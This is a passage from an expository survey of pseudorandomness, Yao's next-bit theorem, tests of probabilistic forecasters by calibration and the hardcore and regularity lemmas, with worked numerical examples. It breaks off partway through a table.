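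Goldreich stresses that the generator's running time is fixed first and that the tests may take longer, for example the cube of that time. The guarantee therefore covers uses that nobody had in mind when the generator was designed. If an efficient program that relies on coin flips gave noticeably different results with generated bits, running the program and examining its results would be a test that the generator fails.

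Older generators had no such guarantee. Programmers checked them against a list of standard statistical tests, and many passed. A linear congruential generator, for example, multiplies the current number by a constant, adds a second constant and keeps the remainder after division by a third. Suppose an observer knows that the divisor is 101 and sees the outputs 7, 89 and 63. The differences between them are 82 and −26, and −26 is equivalent to 75 when dividing by 101. Multiplying the first difference by the multiplier must give the second, up to a multiple of 101, so the multiplier is 12, the only number below 101 whose product with 82 leaves a remainder of 75. Since 12 × 7 is 84, the added constant is 5, and the next output is the remainder of 12 × 63 + 5, which is 54. Blum and Micali cite a proof by Plumstead that an observer can work out such sequences without knowing any of the three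 constants.

### Turning any test into a prediction of the next bit

Blum and Micali originally required only that a generator pass the next-bit test: no efficient procedure that sees the first bits of its output, however many, can guess the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2. Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to the seemingly stronger requirement of passing every polynomial-time test.

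One half of the proof is short. Suppose a procedure guesses some bit of a generated string correctly with probability 0.501. A test can run the procedure and output 1 if the guess is right. The test outputs 1 with probability 0.501 on generated strings and 0.5 on coin flips, so its advantage is 0.001.

The other half, which Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, sets out for students, uses a technique called the hybrid argument. Suppose that a test D outputs 1 on 45 percent of generated strings of 100 bits and on 35 percent of strings of 100 coin flips, so that its advantage is 0.1. Now consider hybrid strings, in which the first i bits come from the generator and the rest are coin flips. Let aᵢ be the probability that D outputs 1 on such a string. Then a₀ is 0.35, a₁₀₀ is 0.45, and

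(a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (a₁₀₀ − a₉₉) = 0.1.

A hundred differences add up to 0.1, so at least one of them is 0.001 or more. Suppose it is the 60th, with a₅₉ = 0.400 and a₆₀ = 0.401. The following procedure then predicts the 60th bit from the first 59:

1. Flip a coin to get a guess c for the 60th bit, and flip 40 more coins for the bits after it.
2. Run D on the 59 known bits followed by these 41.
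3. If D outputs 1, predict c. Otherwise predict the opposite of c.

When c happens to be correct, the string is a hybrid with 60 generated bits, and D outputs 1 with probability 0.401. Over correct and incorrect guesses together, the probability is 0.400, because the string is then a hybrid with 59 generated bits. Half the guesses are correct, so when c is wrong the probability must be 0.399. The prediction is therefore right with probability

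½ × 0.401 + ½ × (1 − 0.399) = 0.501.

In general, the procedure is right with probability ½ + aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁. There is no need to know in advance which position has the large difference, because applying the procedure at a random position gives an average success rate of exactly 0.501. If D outputs 1 less often on generated strings than on coin flips, swapping its two outputs gives the same result.

*On beating the hybrid argument* (Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues, 2010) points out that the argument divides the advantage by the length of the string. For strings of 100 bits, a test with an advantage of 0.1 yields a predictor that is right 50.1 percent of the time. It takes about a hundred strings to notice the test's advantage, but about a million to notice the predictor's. This guarantee is for the worst case. For example, if each of the 100 bits is independently 1 with probability 0.51, a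 test that checks for a majority of 1s has an advantage of about 0.08. The theorem then guarantees a predictor that is right with probability about 0.5008, but always guessing 1 is right with probability 0.51.

The loss does not affect the definition, since a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible. But it matters for strings of a fixed length. To rule out an advantage of 0.1 on a million bits this way, one has to rule out predictors that are right with probability 0.5000001. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) adapts Yao's idea to language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text.

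### Building a generator from a one-way function

Yao's theorem makes generators much easier to construct, because the designer only has to hide one bit at a time. Blum and Micali built a generator from the discrete logarithm problem. It starts with a random number x and repeatedly replaces it with f(x), the remainder when gˣ is divided by a fixed prime. It extracts one bit from each number, which records whether the number lies in the lower half of its range. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could guess this bit of x from f(x) noticeably better than chance could also compute discrete logarithms. Theorists call such a bit hard-core. The last bit of x is not hard-core, because it is easy to compute from f(x).

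With P = 13, g = 2 and a seed of 4, the numbers are 4, 3, 8, 9 and 5. Writing 1 for numbers up to 6 and 0 for the rest gives the bits 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which the generator outputs in reverse order: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The reversal simplifies the proof. Suppose an observer has seen the first two output bits, which belong to 5 and 9. The next bit belongs to the x for which 2ˣ leaves the remainder 9, so even an observer who knows the number 9 would have to guess a hard-core bit of x from f(x). A short table solves this when P is 13, but not when P has hundreds of digits. Since no next bit is predictable, Yao's theorem implies that the output passes every polynomial-time test. Reversing a sequence of coin flips leaves it just as random, so the generator can also output its bits in the original order, as in Stanford's *The Blum-Micali Generator*.

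Later constructions needed weaker assumptions. Yao showed how to build a generator from any one-way permutation, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of each length. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin then found a much simpler method. Given a one-way permutation f and a random input x, they choose a random subset of the positions in x and record whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. This bit is hard to guess from f(x) and the subset. If x has k bits, describing the subset takes another k, so the seed has 2k bits. The output consists of f(x), the subset and the extra bit, for a total of 2k + 1 bits. Because f is a permutation, f(x) is as random as x. Repeating the process produces an output of any polynomial length.

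This fails for one-way functions in general, because their outputs may be visibly non-random. For example, every output might begin with a hundred 0s. In *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (1999), Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues solved the problem by running many independent copies of the function. To any efficient test, the combined output appears to contain more randomness than it really does. Hash functions, which scramble and shorten strings, then condense this apparent randomness into bits that look like fair coin flips.

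The converse is easier to prove. Suppose a generator stretches a k-bit seed to 2k bits, and an efficient algorithm can often recover a seed from the output. A test could run that algorithm on a string and check whether the seed it returns produces the string. The check would often succeed on generated strings but almost never on coin flips, because at most one string in 2ᵏ has a seed. A pseudorandom generator of this kind must therefore be a one-way function, so pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

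The general construction is too inefficient to use. According to Holenstein's *Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*, it needs a seed of about n⁸ bits when the one-way function takes n-bit inputs. For n = 100, that is 10¹⁶ bits, or more than a million gigabytes, ignoring constant factors. Haitner, Reingold and Vadhan (2013) found a simpler and more efficient construction in *Efficiency Improvements in Constructing Pseudorandom Generators from One-Way Functions*.

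### Proofs that depend on an unproved assumption

All these constructions assume that one-way functions exist. The assumption is false if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Håstad and colleagues note that even a proof of P ≠ NP might not establish it. Such a proof would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, but a one-way function must be hard to reverse on typical inputs. There are many candidates besides discrete logarithms, such as multiplying two large primes, which no one has publicly shown how to reverse quickly on a classical computer.

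A proof that a generator is secure therefore shows only that an efficient test against it would yield an efficient solution to some other problem. Security still depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm, known or unknown, solves that problem, although experience covers only the attacks that people have tried. The class of permitted tests can also turn out to be too narrow. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for computing discrete logarithms, so Blum and Micali's generator would fail against an adversary with a large enough quantum computer.

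In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

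The affected systems were thus no stronger before the discovery than after it, even though the attacks known until then had failed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published the day before the statement, Goldwasser (2026) argues that an absence of attacks is not enough, and that confidence should come from systems withstanding rigorous scrutiny and changing in response to discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point also follows from the definitions, because scrutiny adds to the list of tests a system has passed without ever covering the whole class of tests.

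### What the holder of the seed can predict

Suppose a secure generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone who has the seed can run the public program and predict every bit with certainty, so their squared error is zero. An efficient observer without the seed can do almost no better than to predict 1/2 every time. To see why, let q be the observer's probability that the next bit y is 1, based on the bits so far. The observer could turn q into a guess by guessing 1 with probability q. The guess would be right with probability

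½ + 2E[(y − ½)(q − ½)],

and the next-bit test limits this to ½ + ε, where ε is negligible. The squared error of the original prediction is

E[(y − q)²] = ¼ − 2E[(y − ½)(q − ½)] + E[(q − ½)²],

which is therefore at least ¼ − ε. Moving the predictions away from 1/2 gains at most ε and costs the average of (q − ½)².

Encryption can use generated bits that look random to an eavesdropper but that the receiver can reproduce from a shared seed. The sender combines each message bit with a generated bit by exclusive-or, so the message 1011 and the generated bits 0110 give 1101. The receiver uses the seed to generate the same bits and repeats the operation to recover 1011. Kalai proves that an eavesdropper who could tell which of two messages the sender had encrypted would also have a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips.

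If one-way functions exist, anyone can create the situation that Dwork and colleagues describe, in which every outcome is fixed in advance but the constant prediction of 1/2 passes every efficient test. The observer can still easily recognise someone who knows the seed, because that person can announce the bits before they appear.

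## Testing forecasters by calibration, from 1982

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow cannot prove their knowledge the way the holder of a seed can, because the forecast allows for either outcome. Statisticians and economists therefore asked whether a long record of forecasts can distinguish someone who knows the chances from someone who doesn't, and most of them began with calibration.

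### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no combination of bets at their odds is certain to lose. A coherent forecaster starts with a probability for every possible weather history, and each evening calculates the chance of rain tomorrow given everything observed so far. A checker picks days using a selection rule, which may depend on anything known the evening before, including the forecast, and compares the average forecast on those days with how often it rained on them.

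In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must be certain of passing this check. For any such selection of infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of rain tending to zero. There are only countably many computable selections, so, as in Wald's argument, the forecaster is also certain of passing on all of them at once.

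The proof defines the error on each selected day as the outcome minus the forecast, and divides the n-th error by n. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each error has mean zero and variance at most 1/4 given the past. The sum of the divided errors therefore has variance at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however many days the checker selects. Such a sum converges with probability 1, and whenever it does, the average of the undivided errors tends to zero.

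Dawid thought the theorem embarrassing for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and for years the maximum exceeds it 80 percent of the time. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, these events are independent fair coin flips, so the record gives no reason to change the next forecast. A forecaster who corrects for past errors is therefore incoherent. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, accepted the mathematics but pointed out how little coherence requires. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, even though their forecasts will soon turn out to be wrong.

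Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that any two forecasters who pass the calibration test on all computable selections of days must agree in the long run. If both forecasts are computable and one exceeds the other by 0.1 on infinitely many days, those days form a computable selection, and the frequency of rain on them cannot match both forecasters' average forecasts. In 1982, Dawid had thought it doubtful but not impossible that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes.

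In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed that no coherent forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. His argument uses weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. After a forecast of 0.7, for instance, it rains with probability 0.3. Dawid's reply used a simpler rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every forecast is then off by at least 1/2, and all the errors at any one forecast value have the same sign, so they never cancel. If the forecasting method is deterministic, the weather does not need to respond to the forecasts, because anyone who can run the method in advance can write down a sequence on which it fails.

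### Calibration without knowledge

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra avoided this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by letting the forecaster choose each forecast at random. An opponent, traditionally called Nature, may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose today's outcome before seeing today's random draw. Under these rules, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every sequence.

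A later survey, Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011), derives this from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem concerns games between two players with finitely many strategies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both may randomize, neither gains by moving second.

1. Fix the number of days and allow only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each forecast value, take the squared gap between that value and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. The forecaster wants the average of these gaps over all days to be small, and Nature wants it to be large.
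2. Suppose Nature has to move first and announce its strategy, including the odds of any random choices but not their results. The forecaster can then calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest permitted value.
3. On the days with forecast 0.3, the chance of rain always lies between 0.25 and 0.35. If there are many such days, the frequency of rain will almost certainly fall in or very near that range. The average squared gap is then at most about 0.0025, plus a little for luck.
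4. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can guarantee the same expected result when moving first. So there is a single randomized method that does this well against every sequence.

The argument proves that a method exists without constructing it. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an explicit method for a simpler test. The forecaster receives a penalty point when it rains after a forecast below 1/2 or stays dry after a forecast of 1/2 or more, and a credit point otherwise. The test fails anyone whose penalties exceed their credits by more than a small fraction of the days. Someone who knows the chances expects at least as many credits as penalties. Under Dawid's rule, a deterministic forecaster receives a penalty every day.

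To pass in ignorance, keep two totals. Let A be the excess of penalties over credits on days with forecasts of 1/2 or more, and B the excess on the other days, counting a negative excess as zero. Forecast 1/4 with probability A/(A + B) and 3/4 otherwise, or 3/4 if both totals are zero. Suppose A is 30 and B is 10, so the forecast is 1/4 three times in four. If it rains, B rises to 11 with probability 3/4 and A falls to 29 with probability 1/4, and the average change in A² + B² is

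¾ × 21 − ¼ × 59 = 1.

If it stays dry, B falls to 9 or A rises to 31, and the average change in A² + B² is −¾ × 19 + ¼ × 61, which is also 1. In general, A² + B² grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever Nature does. A + B therefore averages at most 141 after 10,000 days, or 1.4 percent of the days.

Richer classes of selection rules do not prevent this. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable collection of rules, such as the set of all computable rules, some randomized method is calibrated on every selection and every sequence. Dawid's argument that two forecasters who both pass must agree no longer applies, because a rule that picks out the days when they disagree has to see both forecasters' random draws. As Foster and Vohra put it, calibration guarantees that someone looking back from a distant date will find the forecasts consistent with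 the record. It does not guarantee anything about future days.

### Sandroni's theorem and the tests that escape it

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem extends well beyond calibration. A forecasting test reads one record of forecasts and outcomes and passes or fails the forecaster, whereas the distinguishers of Dwork and colleagues compare real outcomes with simulated ones. A law of the weather is a rule that gives the chance of rain after every possible history. Sandroni assumed that the test reaches its verdict after a finite number of days and that, whatever the true law, a forecaster who reports its chances passes with probability at least 1 − ε. For any such test, some randomized method passes with the same probability on every sequence, without any knowledge of the weather.

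The proof is another minimax argument, and it relies on a random choice between laws being itself a law. Suppose Nature flips a coin to decide whether every day will have a 0.9 chance of rain or every day a 0.1 chance. A forecaster who knows only this should start at 0.5 and, after one rainy day, move to 0.82. These are truthful forecasts for the combined law, so the test has to pass them. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any strategy that Nature might announce, and Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem implies that a single method works against all of Nature's strategies.

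Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows that the tester chose it from a collection of tests that all pass the true probabilities, because a random choice among those tests is itself a test that passes them. Scoring rules don't help either because, as in the exclusive-or example, the best achievable score depends on how much of the weather is chance, which the tester doesn't know.

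Some tests are very easy to game. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) considers a test that compares the forecaster with a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin flipped on each of ten days, which gives each of the 1,024 possible records a probability of 1/1,024. The forecaster passes by giving the record that occurs a higher probability than that. An ignorant forecaster can pick one record at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This forecaster fails only if the chosen record occurs, which has a probability of 1/1,024.

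Later tests avoid the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. In 2006 Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg dropped the finite deadline. The forecaster states a complete probability law at the start, and the test checks whether the infinite sequence of outcomes falls in a set that has probability one under this law but probability zero under most others. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni designed a test that rejects an ignorant forecaster after a finite but possibly enormous number of days, and never declares that a forecaster has passed. These tests use forecasts for histories that did not happen. In 2008 Shmaya proved that a strategic forecaster can game every Borel test that uses only the forecasts actually made, even one with no deadline. Borel tests include practically any test one could describe.

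Pomatto drops the requirement that the test pass the truth under every law. Suppose everyone accepts that each day has the same unknown chance of rain. The forecaster can no longer announce the combined law from the example above, because its forecasts change from day to day, and any single chance will look wrong in a long record if the true one is different. Pomatto proved that a restricted set of laws permits a reliable test exactly when some weighted average of the laws lies far from every law in the set. A suitable test then passes the forecaster if the announced law gave the actual record a higher probability than that average did. The test's conclusion depends on the true law being in the set, since an expert who knows that the true law lies outside it is not allowed to report that law.

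A tester can also compare several forecasters. Feinberg and Colin Stewart require each forecaster to be calibrated on selections that depend on the other forecasters' predictions, so the test can again use the days on which forecasters disagree, as Dawid's argument required. Such comparisons can identify an informed forecaster if there is one. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if a test must select any forecaster who knows the truth, forecasters can still pass it when none of them knows the truth, by producing false forecasts independently of one another.

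### Tests that only a powerful computer can game

Sandroni's theorem places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, studied forecasters whose computing power is limited. They constructed a test that runs in time proportional to the length of the record, but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard computational problem such as factoring large numbers.

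The test treats the outcomes as a number m followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. It fails the forecaster only if the list is correct and the probabilities the forecaster gave to the list's successive bits, after seeing m, multiply to less than ε. For example, if ε is 0.05 and the outcomes encode 91, then 13 and 7, the forecaster passes if the probabilities for the bits of "13 and 7" multiply to at least 0.05.

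Truthful forecasters rarely fail, because each number has only one correct list of factors. If the true law gives that list a probability below 0.05, the list appears less than 5 percent of the time. But an ignorant forecaster who passes the test on every sequence must give the correct factors of every number a probability of at least 0.05. Anyone could then factor a number by feeding it to the forecaster, generating bits with the forecast probabilities and checking the result. This would take about 20 attempts on average.

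Fortnow and Vohra also described a test based on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. To game it, a forecaster must be able to solve every problem that a computer with a polynomial amount of memory can solve in any length of time. Hu and Shmaya constructed a fast test that no computable method can game, provided the true probabilities are rational numbers. But for any computable test, some method can game it using an oracle for the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

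These results show that a weak checker can have a test that every informed forecaster is likely to pass and that no ignorant forecaster of limited computing power can be sure of passing. Sandroni's theorem had ruled out such a test for forecasters of unlimited power. The protection is narrow, because the factoring test passes everyone if the weather sequence never encodes a correct factorization, and an ignorant forecaster can still pass every calibration test in polynomial time. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test.

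### Defensive forecasting

In 2005 Vladimir Vovk and colleagues returned to Ville's gambler and turned the ignorant forecaster's strategy into a general method of prediction. Before each forecast, a sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. A positive stake is a bet on rain, and a negative stake is a bet against it. After the forecaster has chosen p and the outcome y is known, the sceptic gains S(p)(y − p).

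If the stake S changes continuously with the forecast p, the forecaster can always keep the sceptic from gaining. If S is zero at some forecast, the forecaster chooses that forecast. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster chooses 1, so the sceptic pays the full price for a bet on rain and cannot profit. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster chooses 0. Vovk called this method defensive forecasting, and it needs no randomization. Dawid's counterexample corresponds to a stake that jumps from 1 to −1 at p = 1/2 without ever being zero. Against that sceptic the forecaster has to randomize, and choosing 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability limits the sceptic's expected gain to 0.01.

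To become calibrated, the forecaster can invent a sceptic who bets that past errors will continue, giving more weight to errors made at forecasts close to the new forecast p. Suppose it rained after a forecast of 0.2 and stayed dry after one of 0.8, so the errors were 0.8 and −0.8. If the weight of each error is 1 minus the distance between its forecast and p, the sceptic's stake for p between 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.8(1 − 2p). The defensive forecast is 0.5, where the stake is zero. Because the sceptic gains nothing from each day's bet, a sum of squares grows by at most a constant each day, as A² + B² did, and the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of days.

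Collina and colleagues present a modern version that works for any finite list of N tests. In each of T rounds, the forecaster sees a case x, gives a forecast p and then learns the outcome, which an adversary may choose based on everything that has happened before. Each test is a rule for betting an amount between −1 and 1 that depends on x and p.

1. Give every test the same weight.
2. When a case arrives, average the tests' bets according to their weights. The result is the stake S(p) of one imaginary sceptic.
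3. Choose a forecast, at random if necessary, so that this sceptic expects no gain whether or not the outcome occurs.
4. After the outcome, raise the weights of the tests whose bets gained and lower the others.

By a standard theorem about such weighting schemes, the sceptic's average gain per round is at most about √(log N / T) below that of the best single test. Since the sceptic gains nothing, no single test can have an average gain above this bound. The list can include the opposite of every test, so the same bound applies to errors in both directions. The forecasts are therefore outcome indistinguishable on the observed record, with error about √(log N / T), even though an adversary chose the data. With a million tests, reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 140,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, and squaring the number of tests doubles the number of rounds. The rate is the best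 possible even when a fixed law generates the data.

This algorithm has to go through the whole list of tests in every round. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids that for certain infinite classes, such as all linear functions of the recorded features up to a given size, and also handles outcomes more complicated than yes or no. In one example, a joint forecast of rainfall in all 50 US states has to pass tests of each state's average rainfall and of how rainfall in any two states varies together, since a storm in Massachusetts probably reaches Rhode Island too. The total error over T days is again about √T. Farina and Perdomo point out that chance alone would produce an error of that size if the forecasts were the true probabilities, so on these tests a forecaster who doesn't know the true probabilities does about as well as one who does.

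### How fast calibration error can shrink

Calibration is more demanding than passing a short list of tests. For each forecast value, the error is the absolute value of the sum of outcomes minus forecasts on the days that received it, and the total calibration error is the sum of these errors. If forecasts are multiples of 1/m, the sums can have about 2ᵐ combinations of signs, and each combination amounts to a separate test. The logarithm of that number is proportional to m, so the method above gives a total error of about √(mT), and rounding adds at most about T/m. The two are equal when m is the cube root of T, and the total is then about T^(2/3). Over a million days, this gives about 100 forecast values and an average error of about 0.01.

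Foster and Vohra's bound of T^(2/3) was the best known for more than two decades, until Yuval Dagan and colleagues improved it in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). Their proof did not specify how far the exponent falls below 2/3. It also relied on a minimax argument in which the forecaster learns each day's true chance, so it did not immediately yield a fast algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a fast algorithm, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) addresses the size of the improvement.

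In the other direction, if fair coin flips decide the weather, any forecaster has a total error of about √T. Even if the forecaster always says 1/2, the number of rainy days will differ from T/2 by roughly that much. Dagan and colleagues showed that a cleverer opponent can force an error of about T^0.54.

Part of the difficulty comes from treating forecasts of 0.500 and 0.501 as unrelated. Smooth calibration error allows only tests whose bets change gradually with the forecast, and forecasters can keep it to about √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that this is essentially the best they can do, improving on the previous lower bound of T^(1/3).

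| Total error over a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors | Forecaster can guarantee | Opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fixed tests | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Smooth calibration | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calibration | somewhat below 10,000 | 1,800 |

Multicalibration is also harder when learning from a fixed set of examples. An error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples for a short list of tests, but about 1/ε³ for multicalibration, according to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*.

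## The hardcore lemma and the regularity lemma, 1995 to 2009

Every bit from a secure generator is unpredictable to an observer without the seed, but most functions are only partly unpredictable. Suppose that g assigns 0 or 1 to each string of n bits, and that no small circuit computes it correctly on more than 90 percent of the strings. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo proved that there is then a fixed set of strings on which g is hard for all small circuits at once, even if each circuit fails on a different tenth of the strings.

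### A set on which the function looks like coin flips

A function g is δ-hard for circuits of size s if every such circuit gives the wrong answer on at least a fraction δ of the inputs. As Kumar (2025) explains in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, one can easily find a set on which a single circuit does no better than guessing, by combining inputs it gets wrong with an equal number it gets right. But another circuit may do well on that set. If g is δ-hard, Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma provides one set H, called a hardcore set, such that no circuit up to some smaller size s′ computes g correctly on more than a fraction ½ + γ of H. Here γ can be any small positive number, but a smaller γ means a smaller s′.

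Impagliazzo's set contains a fraction δ of all inputs. Holenstein's *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* (2004) doubled this to 2δ, the largest fraction that can be guaranteed. If δ is 0.1, the set contains a fifth of the inputs. A circuit that guesses on that fifth and is right everywhere else errs on 10 percent of inputs, the minimum under the hardness assumption. If a set of 30 percent were guaranteed, every small circuit would err on at least about 15 percent of inputs, but some 0.1-hard functions have small circuits that err on only 10 percent.

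If a circuit covered by the lemma does reach 90 percent accuracy, almost all its errors lie in H. With γ = 0.01, it gets at least 49 percent of H wrong, which is 9.8 percent of all inputs. Errors outside H can therefore make up at most 0.2 percent of all inputs. The circuit is nearly always right on the four-fifths of inputs outside H, but does little better than guessing on H.

Holenstein used this to strengthen weak secrets. Suppose two people exchange messages to agree on a bit that an efficient eavesdropper can guess 90 percent of the time. By the lemma, they can treat the bit as perfectly secret in a fifth of cases and as public in the rest. If they repeat the exchange 20 times and take the exclusive-or of the 20 bits, the chance that all 20 are public is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. Otherwise at least one bit looks like a coin flip to the eavesdropper, and so does the exclusive-or.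 The eavesdropper's success rate falls to about 50.6 percent, plus a small allowance for γ. The general form of this result, Yao's XOR lemma, is older than the hardcore lemma.

The lemma guarantees that H exists, but not that a small circuit can recognise it. For example, let g be 0 on four-fifths of the inputs and a hard-core bit like Blum and Micali's on an easily recognised fifth. Small circuits then get g wrong on about 10 percent of inputs at best, but a small predictor can give 0 on the easy inputs and 1/2 on the hard ones, with a squared error of 0.05. Suppose instead that someone chose every value of g at random, making it 1 with probability 0.9. Always answering 1 is also wrong about 10 percent of the time, and a small circuit can hardly do better. The hardcore set consists of the inputs with value 0 and a random selection of equally many with value 1. No small circuit can recognise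 this set, because about 90 percent of the values are 1 in any large set that a small circuit can recognise. The best small predictor gives 0.9 on every input, with a squared error of 0.09. Both predictors are calibrated, but only the first one's forecasts distinguish the hardcore inputs from the rest.

### A proof by a game, and its cost

Impagliazzo's paper contains two proofs, one of them due to Noam Nisan. Holenstein's refinement of Nisan's proof starts by assuming that the lemma is false. This means that for every set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs, some circuit of size s′ is correct on more than a fraction ½ + γ of that set.

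1. Imagine a game in which one player picks a set of this size and the other picks a circuit. The second player's score is the fraction of the set on which the circuit is right. By assumption, this player can beat ½ + γ after hearing the first player's choice, and a short argument extends this to random choices of sets. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of circuits beats roughly ½ + γ on every set.
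2. Draw about n/γ² circuits from the mixture. This is enough for their votes on every input to be close to those of the full mixture. On every set of the required size, the average circuit in the collection is therefore right more than half the time.
3. Combine the votes. The inputs on which at least half the votes are wrong make up less than a fraction 2δ of the total, since otherwise they would contradict step 2. A simple majority vote therefore errs on less than 2δ, but a contradiction requires an error below δ.
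4. To gain the missing factor of two, randomize when the vote is close. Let S be the fraction 2δ of inputs with the fewest correct votes, and let c be the largest lead that the correct answer has on any of them. Answer 1 with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 1 trails by c, to 1, when it leads by c. This rule is always right outside S and right more than half the time inside it, so its total error is below δ.

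Fixing the best random choices turns this rule into an ordinary circuit of about s′n/γ² operations. If the circuit's size is at most s, it contradicts the assumption that g is δ-hard.

H is therefore hard only for much smaller circuits. For a set whose size is some constant times δ, the best known bound gives an s′ of about sγ²/log(1/δ). If δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a function that is 0.1-hard for circuits of a billion operations has a hardcore set against circuits of about 30,000 operations, ignoring constant factors. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio explained this reduction in circuit size by connecting the lemma to boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. Any boosting algorithm yields a proof of the hardcore lemma, and the size of the combined predictor determines how much smaller s′ is than s.

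Most of this loss is unavoidable. Guy Blanc and three colleagues proved this for some ranges of s and γ in 2024, and Kumar extended the result to nearly all ranges with a simpler proof. For a random function that depends only on the first k bits of the input, a circuit must be roughly as large as the whole table of 2ᵏ values to be right on 90 percent of inputs. But a much smaller circuit can do slightly better than chance by storing only the more common value in each block of 10,000 table entries. In 10,000 coin flips, the more common side comes up about 50.4 percent of the time on average, so a table 10,000 times smaller is right on about 50.4 percent of inputs. Kumar mixes the function with pseudorandom noise that a small circuit can compute and remove, so that a small circuit can beat chance on any set H, however it was chosen. No set is then hard for circuits of size about sγ², though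 it remains open whether the factor log(1/δ) is also necessary.

### A simulator for any function

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a more general result that does not require g to be hard. Theorists now call it the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. Let g be any function that assigns each case x a number from 0 to 1, and take any class of tests f with values between −1 and 1. For every ε there is a simulator h, also with values from 0 to 1, that combines at most about 1/ε² of the tests and satisfies

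| E[ f(x) (g(x) − h(x)) ] | ≤ ε

for every f in the class. This is the formula for a test's advantage from the first section, with f as the weight and g in place of the outcome. The simulator is thus a predictor of g that passes every test in the class, a property that Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, identify with multiaccuracy.

The proof is an algorithm for building h.

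1. Start with h(x) = 0 for every x.
2. If no test has an advantage above ε, stop.
3. Otherwise take a test f with E[f(g − h)] > ε, reversing its sign if necessary. Replace h by h + εf, then raise any negative values to 0 and lower any values above 1 to 1. Return to step 2.

To see that this stops, let D be the squared distance E[(g − h)²]. Before the cut-off at 0 and 1, its new value is

E[(g − h − εf)²] = D − 2ε E[f(g − h)] + ε² E[f²].

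The second term subtracts more than 2ε², and the third adds at most ε², so D falls by more than ε². The cut-off cannot increase D, because g lies between 0 and 1. Since D starts at no more than 1 and is never negative, the algorithm makes at most 1/ε² adjustments. This bound does not depend on g or on the number of tests in the class. With ε = 0.1, it is 100. Starting from h(x) = ½ would make the initial D at most ¼ and reduce the bound to 25. The earlier repair of the 0.8 predictor, which added 0.1 to every prediction, was one such adjustment.

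For example, let the cases be pairs of fair coin flips a and b, and let g equal 1 when both are 1. The tests are the constant 1, the bit a, the bit b and their negatives. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm stops after four steps.

| Test added | h if only a is 1 | h if only b is 1 | h if both are 1 | Squared distance to g | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
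| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.205 | 0.225 |
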